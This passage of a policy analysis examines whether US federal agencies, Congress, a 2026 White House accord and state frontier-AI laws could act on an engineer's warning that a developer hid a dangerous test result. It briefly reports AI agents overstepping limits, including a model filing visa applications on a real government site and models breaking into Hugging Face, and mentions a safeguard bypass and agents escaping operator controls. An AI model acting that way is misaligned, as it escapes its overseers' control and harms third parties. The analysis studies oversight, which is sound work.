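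Both sides could be right about different warnings. If the engineer's letter is about a model that helps build biological weapons, White House officials have an obvious reason to want to see it quickly. If it also shows that a company in the September accord hid a result from its own safety file, it embarrasses a president who has just asked the industry to police itself. The same officials would have a reason to settle the matter quietly or leave it alone.

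## Voluntary agreements and White House oversight of new models

During 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to arrange a review of new models before release, signed an accord with six AI companies, and put the director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force. These steps gave officials no new legal authority over developers, but they may have given some officials more political backing to use the authority they already had. In June, the Commerce Department used an existing power to force two models off the market. The pessimist's argument depends on the White House not wanting officials to act against leading developers, which was roughly true in 2025 but seems less true after these events.

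### A review that developers can decline

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers against attacks that use AI. In Section 3, which deals with new models, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

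The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", not on the public release date. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer can also offer much less time.

Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as voluntary oversight without licensing. But this clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used some of that authority ten days later.

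If the engineer's company takes part in the review, government testers may already have the model when the letter arrives, and they could learn from the letter what to look for. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a missing result about biological weapons would not affect whether the model is covered. But a model that is dangerous in biology may well be good at hacking too, and the government might have it for that reason. Even then, there are conditions on how agencies may use the model. If the company doesn't take part, the testers won't have the model, which is one of the coverage gaps that the Congressional Research Service warns about.

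Because the tests and the threshold are classified, an ordinary engineer cannot know whether the model should have been covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors. A developer's own staff could also catch some mistakes because they know what the model did in the company's tests, but Trump's order does not give them anyone to tell. The order uses the word "insider" once, in a list of protections required for the government's access to a model, where it refers to the risk that someone with access will leak or steal something.

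The agencies finished the framework at about the 60-day mark. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. By mid-November, the NSA and the federal testing center were running the tests, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on the website of the software company Emergent.

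The secrecy makes it harder for the engineer to use the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which requires reporting a suspected violation of law. If the framework asks companies to submit their own test results along with the model, a company that falsely told the NSA its tests had found nothing might have broken the law, and the engineer could report that. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime even when the submission is voluntary, though simply leaving a result out is harder to prosecute when no rule required the company to include it. But the engineer doesn't know what the framework asks for, and probably doesn't know what the company sent.

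### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, the day Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", he also signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the other signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
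- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The companies agreed to four layers of controls. They are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

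In principle, the accord fits the engineer's case well, because a safety file that omits a dangerous result is a failure of the company's monitoring that any of the other three layers might catch. The accord also covers biology and chemistry, which Executive Order 14409's threshold does not.

But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them in the meantime. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

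The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

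The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its hiring commitments. They do less to ensure that the work gets done, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and release a model the next morning without missing a deadline. If the engineer's ten days had begun in early December, they would have ended before any of the deadlines.

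### A task force without powers of its own

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

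The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, its members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability".

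The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Instead, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

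A task force created by a president cannot fine or subpoena a company unless a statute gives it that power, and no statute mentions the SI Force. But its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving customers, and Michael's department is a very large buyer of technology. If the SI Force took the engineer's letter seriously, a member could take it back to an agency that already has the authority to act. The members would also know that the president had put them there to deal with AI, which an FTC lawyer could not have assumed in 2025.

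### Whether the October reporting requirement binds anyone

Five days after Trump announced the task force, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published a statement from the task force's leaders. Anthropic had just told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional."

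Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the leaders cited no statute, regulation or executive order. The closest they came to a legal basis was mentioning the September accord, which they called a memorandum of understanding, and saying that companies should "honor their obligations". Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders also did not explain what would happen to a company that kept quiet. A press statement has no legal force of its own, so the October requirement almost certainly binds nobody.

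Six days after its leaders declared a reporting process compulsory, the SI Force assigned Michael to design it. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

In mid-November, the SI Force reportedly urged agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they reported incidents voluntarily. The only source for this is Emergent, which is a thin one, and agencies could ignore the recommendation. If the report is right, the administration replaced a vague threat with an incentive within about five weeks. On November 30, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

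The statement may still have had some effect. It told Anthropic to be open with the public, and Anthropic published a report on several incidents late the same day. But Anthropic had already come forward on its own, so it might well have published the report anyway.

The engineer's finding might not count as an incident in any case. As Hoefer describes the October guidance, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A model that escaped from its test environment would qualify, but one that gave testers good instructions for making a pathogen probably would not, because the testers had asked for them. A company could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still not mention the result missing from its safety file.

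The accord now has one indirect link to enforceable law. On December 3, the Justice Department cited it in a memo on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. In *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, Smalley (2026) reports that prosecutors may ask how a company tracks risks and how its managers learn of incidents, and may give credit for detecting and reporting problems. The department wrote that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the memo "creates no new legal obligations."

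Ignoring the accord is not itself a crime. But if a company has broken some other law, prosecutors may treat it more harshly when its controls exist only on paper. They will also consider willful blindness, and an engineer's written warning that managers chose not to read would be useful evidence of that.

### Can the government stop a release?

The sources seem to disagree about whether new models need government approval before release. The Congressional Research Service describes a voluntary system without licensing. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If approval is already the practice, the engineer's warning could matter a great deal, because somebody in government could refuse it.

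The best evidence for the second view is the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On June 12, the government issued a directive under its export control powers that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*.

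The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that would let users scan software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too, and that it did not justify a shutdown. Early coverage reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. But according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a method.

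Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a review and work with Anthropic. Access began returning on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 came back gradually. Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for organizations in the United States, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before widening access.

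For 18 days, Anthropic could not sell its newest models without the government's permission, and some of the limits on Mythos 5 lasted longer. The government had used an export law to require approval after release. This probably affects what other companies do before release, because a developer that skips the voluntary review now knows that Commerce could shut its product down three days after launch. It therefore has a strong commercial reason to hear the government's objections first. A voluntary review can come to work like an approval process in this way without any change in the law.

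The disagreement therefore arises mostly because one side is describing the law and the other is describing how companies behave. The government has no general power to block a model for being dangerous, but it can sometimes get the same result with a power intended for something else. Hashim and colleagues make their remark in passing and give no example of a blocked release. They also write that the bills would give the government the power to block dangerous models, which suggests that it does not already have a general power to do so.

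How much this helps depends on which kind of leverage officials use. Export controls have been the most powerful, but they affected American customers in June partly by accident. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because barring only foreign nationals would have required identifying them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for AI developers and their customers, suggests that companies assess whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the next directive might leave a dangerous model on sale to Americans.

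The government can use procurement to hurt a company that sells to the Pentagon by canceling its contracts, but the model stays available to everyone else. Public pressure got the accord's signatories to accept dates in December and may have hurried Anthropic's disclosures in October. Neither procurement nor public pressure is publicly known to have held back a release, whereas export controls removed access to Fable 5.

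The June directive is moderately encouraging for the engineer. Officials acted within days on a specific technical finding from researchers outside government, and the engineer's letter could be just as specific. In principle, Commerce could also issue such a directive before a launch. But the finding was about hacking, the danger this administration has worried about most. The researchers also worked for Amazon, which could support them, and they had described a weakness in another company's product. The engineer would be accusing their own employer, and officials might be unable to check the claim without that employer's help.

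### What an insider gets from all this

The review, the accord and the task force were all designed for companies that are willing to tell the government something. None of the published commitments requires anyone to accept a report from an employee, protect the person who made it or follow it up. Michael's reporting system is for the companies. The engineer can write to Clayton, but would have no more assurance of an answer than anyone else who writes to a senior official.

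The external auditor might be the most useful of the new recipients. Auditors can ask for the original test results without a subpoena because the company has agreed to give them access. An engineer who told the auditor which result to ask for could save the auditor weeks of work. But the company chooses the auditor and sets the contract terms. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to pass them to the government. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to officials, so it would not obviously protect an engineer who gave a private auditor something the company had not agreed to share.

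The internal safety team may be easier to reach, and an honest team could correct the safety file before the release. But the team works for the employer, and employers retaliated against most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study. An engineer who goes to the team first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but also lets it know who is likely to report the problem elsewhere.

### The case for cooperation, and how long it might last

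The administration has a reasonable argument for relying on cooperation. In Executive Order 14409, Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Cooperation can also be faster. The six companies accepted a deadline for hiring auditors about two months after they signed the accord, while Biden's administration spent almost 15 months on a reporting rule and never finished it.

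Companies may also be more candid when they don't expect punishment. Hoefer points out that an honest incident report, with details of what failed and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A developer that fears a lawsuit will let its lawyers write the report. This is a good argument about accidents that companies are prepared to admit to, but it does little for the engineer, whose company has decided to hide something and would hide it from a friendly official too.

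The main objection is that nobody can enforce these promises. If a company hires a weak auditor or stops holding board reviews, Clayton can criticize it in public or ask a colleague to find some other law it has broken. The White House isn't bound either. It can lose interest in the accord, or hold companies it dislikes to its terms while overlooking the failures of companies it favors. This gives companies a reason to stay in favor, which they can do without being careful. The task force might also be much less receptive to an insider whose company is in good standing with the president.

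Trump's statements are the best guide to how stable the backing is, and they changed several times in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the accord, and within another week he announced the SI Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

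These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump seems to have become more willing to say that the risks are real, while his opposition to regulation has hardly changed. This gives an official holding the engineer's letter a partial mandate, which would not extend to proposing a binding rule. Calling the company, pressing it to explain itself and asking it to delay would all fit what the president has said since late September. Using export controls again would fit what his administration did in June, at least if the danger could pass as a national security threat.

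The arrangement is weakest when a developer refuses to hand over its safety file, because the refusal would break no law that the SI Force enforces. Truman faced a larger version of this problem when he seized the steel mills. He had a mandate but lost because no statute authorized the seizure. Clayton would need an official with the power to compel an answer, and one of his vice chairs, Ferguson, runs an agency that has it.

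## Federal enforcement agencies and congressional investigators

By October 2026, at least one federal agency with general powers over business had the political backing to use them against a leading AI developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chair was helping to run the president's AI task force. The pessimist's third premise, that such agencies lack this backing, was a reasonable guess in 2025 but is wrong about the FTC. However, the FTC can act only on some kinds of warning, and the president can now fire its commissioners for acting on one he dislikes.

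### Which warnings the FTC can use

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries, so it covers AI companies without mentioning them. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

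Suppose the engineer's company has told the public that it tests every model for help with biological weapons and never releases one that fails. If the engineer has a result showing that the new model failed, FTC lawyers can compare it with the company's promise. They wouldn't have to work out how dangerous the model is, which few of them could do. The engineer can also report the contradiction as a suspected violation of law, which the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires.

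If the company has never said anything about biological weapons, the model is just as dangerous, but the engineer has no false claim to point to. Many real cases would probably fall in between. A company might publish a summary of its tests in which every statement is true but the alarming test is left out. The FTC could call this a half-truth, because readers would assume that the summary included the worst results. The company could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and usefulness, and that nobody's choice depended on a test involving pathogens. Ten days before release, the company may not have published anything about the new model, so the FTC would have to rely on general promises in the company's safety policy.

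The ban on unfair practices doesn't require a false statement, so in principle it could cover a danger the company didn't disclose. But most of the people a biological weapon would hurt are not the company's customers, and the FTC has recently been wary of blaming a toolmaker for what users might do. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. The commission reasoned that possible misuse by customers did not make the tool unlawful. It might treat the risk of helping someone make a pathogen differently, but an insider's lawyer could not count on that.

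The FTC is therefore a better place to report that a company lied about children's safety or about who can read users' chats than to report most of the catastrophic risks that worry AI researchers.

### What the FTC can demand and what it can stop

The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. With the engineer's letter, FTC lawyers could specifically demand the safety file and the missing test result. Neither the federal testing center nor the SI Force can compel a company to hand them over.

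The FTC can also ask a judge for a temporary order against a company that it has reason to believe is breaking the law or about to. Judges sometimes grant these orders within days, so the FTC might be able to act before the engineer's deadline. But in a deception case the unlawful act is the misleading claim, so the company could withdraw the claim or publish the missing result, then release the model on schedule. Publication would still help, because customers, rivals and other officials would learn what the engineer knew.

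The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company has also broken a more specific rule. It can fine a company for violating an existing FTC order, so a first case matters partly because it can put such an order in place.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls the inquiry the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

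On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC would hardly need marketing materials just to learn how the incidents happened, so its lawyers are probably comparing what the companies promised with what they did.

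On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC also plans to question METR, a research group that tests developers' models for dangerous abilities. This could greatly help an insider, because an outside tester may hold records that confirm a warning even if the company's own files don't.

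The companies have said little in public, and neither answered requests for comment on September 30. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded testimony. It has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. In its filing for the share sale, it also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

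No public account credits an insider with prompting the investigation. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, and that the attack made the issue more urgent. The official did not explain where the earlier concerns came from. FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so an employee could have contributed without anyone outside knowing, but there is no evidence that one did.

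The investigation improves the engineer's chances, at least at Anthropic or OpenAI. The engineer could send the letter to lawyers who are already asking for this kind of document, and could tell them if the company's answer left something out. Deliberately hiding records from a pending federal investigation can be a crime. But the engineer has ten days, and the FTC took at least 12 weeks after opening the inquiry to send its first demands.

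### The president's control of the commission

To limit the president's control over the FTC, Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

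Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court, which ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States. In his view, these are all uses of executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to fire the people who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

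The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service expects, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that the president can now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. A separate decision the same day kept the Federal Reserve governors' protection from such removal. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department.

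As a vice chair of the SI Force, Ferguson attended its December 3 meeting with the accord's six signatories, Stan reported. He was also FTC chair as of mid-October, and the FTC had subpoenaed two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, seven weeks before the meeting. He is helping to negotiate voluntary promises with companies that the FTC may sue.

Trump is also choosing Ferguson's colleagues. On November 10 he nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the FTC, to be a commissioner, according to *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (Appel, 2026). Mufarrige took over the agency's consumer protection bureau in 2025, months before the commission set aside the Rytr order.

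### Whether control makes the FTC bolder

Closeness to the White House has arguably made the FTC more willing to take on a leading developer. Trump has said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for harm they cause. Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. He has also agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems. A chair who says these things with the president's support is in a stronger position than an independent chair the White House is trying to undermine.

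The FTC's independence did not guarantee enforcement, either. The agency sent OpenAI a long list of demands in July 2023, when its commissioners still had legal protection from removal, and no public case followed.

The counterargument is that a president who can order an investigation can also order its end. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, says that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. Presumably it also makes enforcement more responsive when a sitting president changes his mind. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to drop theories that burdened AI companies, and in a December 2025 order Trump enlisted the agency in the effort to override state AI laws. Fifteen months after the July instruction, the FTC was subpoenaing the industry's leaders.

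The choice of targets could also become political. Anthropic, which has had poor relations with parts of the administration, is the only company the FTC has named as having executives called to testify. Curi writes that this focus appears to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had recently admitted to several serious incidents. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day. The evidence so far fits either explanation, and a demand for testimony from executives at a company with better White House connections would help to settle the question.

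Ferguson also distrusts the industry's warnings that AI is dangerous. He has said that AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law. He might therefore see an engineer's warning about human extinction as part of that campaign, while a complaint that the company had lied to its customers would confirm what he already suspects.

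The FTC in late 2026 seems more likely to act against a leading developer than it was a year earlier, but less likely to do so if the president objects. For the engineer, the company's standing at the White House may therefore matter nearly as much as the evidence in the letter.

### The route through investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. A company breaks the law if it makes a false statement about an important fact, or tells a misleading half-truth, in connection with buying or selling its securities. This applies to private companies when they sell shares, but public companies must disclose much more, which gives insiders more statements to check. Google and Meta have been public for years. Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 extended this kind of disclosure to a company whose main business is frontier AI.

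In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence about a fact does not violate the SEC's main antifraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. Offering documents have stricter requirements, and a company can be liable for leaving out facts it had a duty to include. Omitting the test result might not be fraud if the engineer's company told investors only that AI carries risks, but the result probably matters if the company told them that its new flagship model had passed all its safety tests.

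It is easier to show that a dangerous test result matters to investors than that it matters to someone choosing a chatbot. After the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models in June, anyone buying shares in a frontier developer would want to know if its next product had a hidden flaw that might lead to another shutdown.

The SEC also offers insiders stronger incentives and protections than the FTC does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. On a $20 million penalty, that would be $2 million to $6 million, at least as much as the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer and can sue an employer that retaliates.

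An SEC rule also forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a 2024 complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. But neither the rule nor the act helps an engineer who reports a public danger with no plausible connection to investors.

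The SEC can subpoena records, seek penalties and bar executives from running public companies. It can also suspend a share offering whose documents contain an important falsehood, which could be a powerful threat to a company about to raise billions of dollars. But it cannot stop the company from releasing a model, so it would have to rely on executives choosing to delay the launch to protect the share sale.

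There is much less evidence about the SEC's political mandate to pursue frontier developers than about the FTC's. The president probably has similar control over both agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and would know what it could do with the engineer's letter.

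### What a congressional committee can do

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate, which plainly includes AI safety, even if it doesn't suspect that a company has broken the law. It can therefore investigate an insider's warning about a danger on which the company has said nothing false, the kind of report that the FTC and the SEC find hardest to use.

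The committee could demand the safety file, question the chief executive under oath and publish what it learned. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in hearings, even if they reveal a trade secret. A company with a launch in ten days might well postpone it rather than explain the missing result on television. Developers can change their plans quickly when they want to. Walker reports that in late September OpenAI said it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests.

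If the company released the model anyway, the committee couldn't order it to stop, fine it or revoke a license. Congress would have to pass a statute to do that. A committee can send the evidence to the FTC or the SEC, but the leaders of both agencies answer to the president.

Enforcing a subpoena can also be slow. A chamber can vote to hold someone in criminal contempt, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also go to court itself, which may take months. Most companies negotiate long before that, and negotiation could easily use up the ten days. Committees have few staff who could tell a dangerous result from a badly designed test, so they would probably need outside experts.

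The engineer has less protection when going to Congress than when going to the SEC, unless the warning involves fraud at a public company. The trade-secret immunity wouldn't cover testimony at a public hearing, or a report of a danger that breaks no law. Protection is therefore weakest for an engineer whose company has broken no law, even though that engineer has the best reason to go to Congress. A subpoena might help a little, because the engineer could then say the testimony was compulsory.

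### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. Until then, Republicans chair every committee and largely decide who gets a subpoena, so a Democrat who receives a warning can write to the company and talk to reporters but usually can't compel an answer. Democratic chairs will be able to compel answers from January.

In the new Congress, people who don't depend on Trump's approval will control a federal power to demand documents from AI companies for the first time since he returned to office. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Law firms have some reason to predict such investigations because they sell their services to the companies facing them, but the forecast is plausible. Candidates of both parties campaigned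 on AI, and an opposition party can embarrass the president by investigating companies he has trusted to police themselves.

The new majority will also have some influence over the agencies. The Senate has to confirm FTC commissioners, and if it hasn't voted on Mufarrige by the time the current Congress ends, Trump will probably have to nominate him again, to a Senate that Democrats control. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require a commission to have a minimum number of members present before it acts, which would give the Senate more leverage over appointments, but that would take a law. Blocking a nominee could leave the FTC with fewer people to approve a case against a developer, which is the opposite of what most supporters of AI safety want.

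The election doesn't give any committee the power to stop a release, and Trump can still veto a bill that would. The change in control also comes slightly too late for an engineer who writes in early December, because the ten days would run out with Republicans still in charge. But a Democrat about to become a chair could call the company, ask for the missing result and mention that a subpoena would follow in January.

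## State laws that give officials power over frontier developers

The pessimist's fourth premise is that federal action is displacing the state laws that give officials power over frontier developers. This premise is important because state officials don't answer to the president.

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws written for frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress or a court intervenes first. None lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model. But they make some of a company's own safety promises legally binding, so the engineer may be able to report a broken promise as a violation of the law.

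### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state model.

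The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same number, but the states also count the computing used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties, and the main fines, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

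A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, and how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing those assessments and their results. It must follow the framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

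| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
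| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
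| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

All three states also require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models inside the company. This includes models the public may not know about yet.

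Illinois went furthest on checking what companies report. It is the first state to require independent annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Unlike signatories of the September accord, the company must also send the auditor's report to the government. The report goes to the emergency agency and the attorney general, but the company can redact that copy to protect trade secrets or security.

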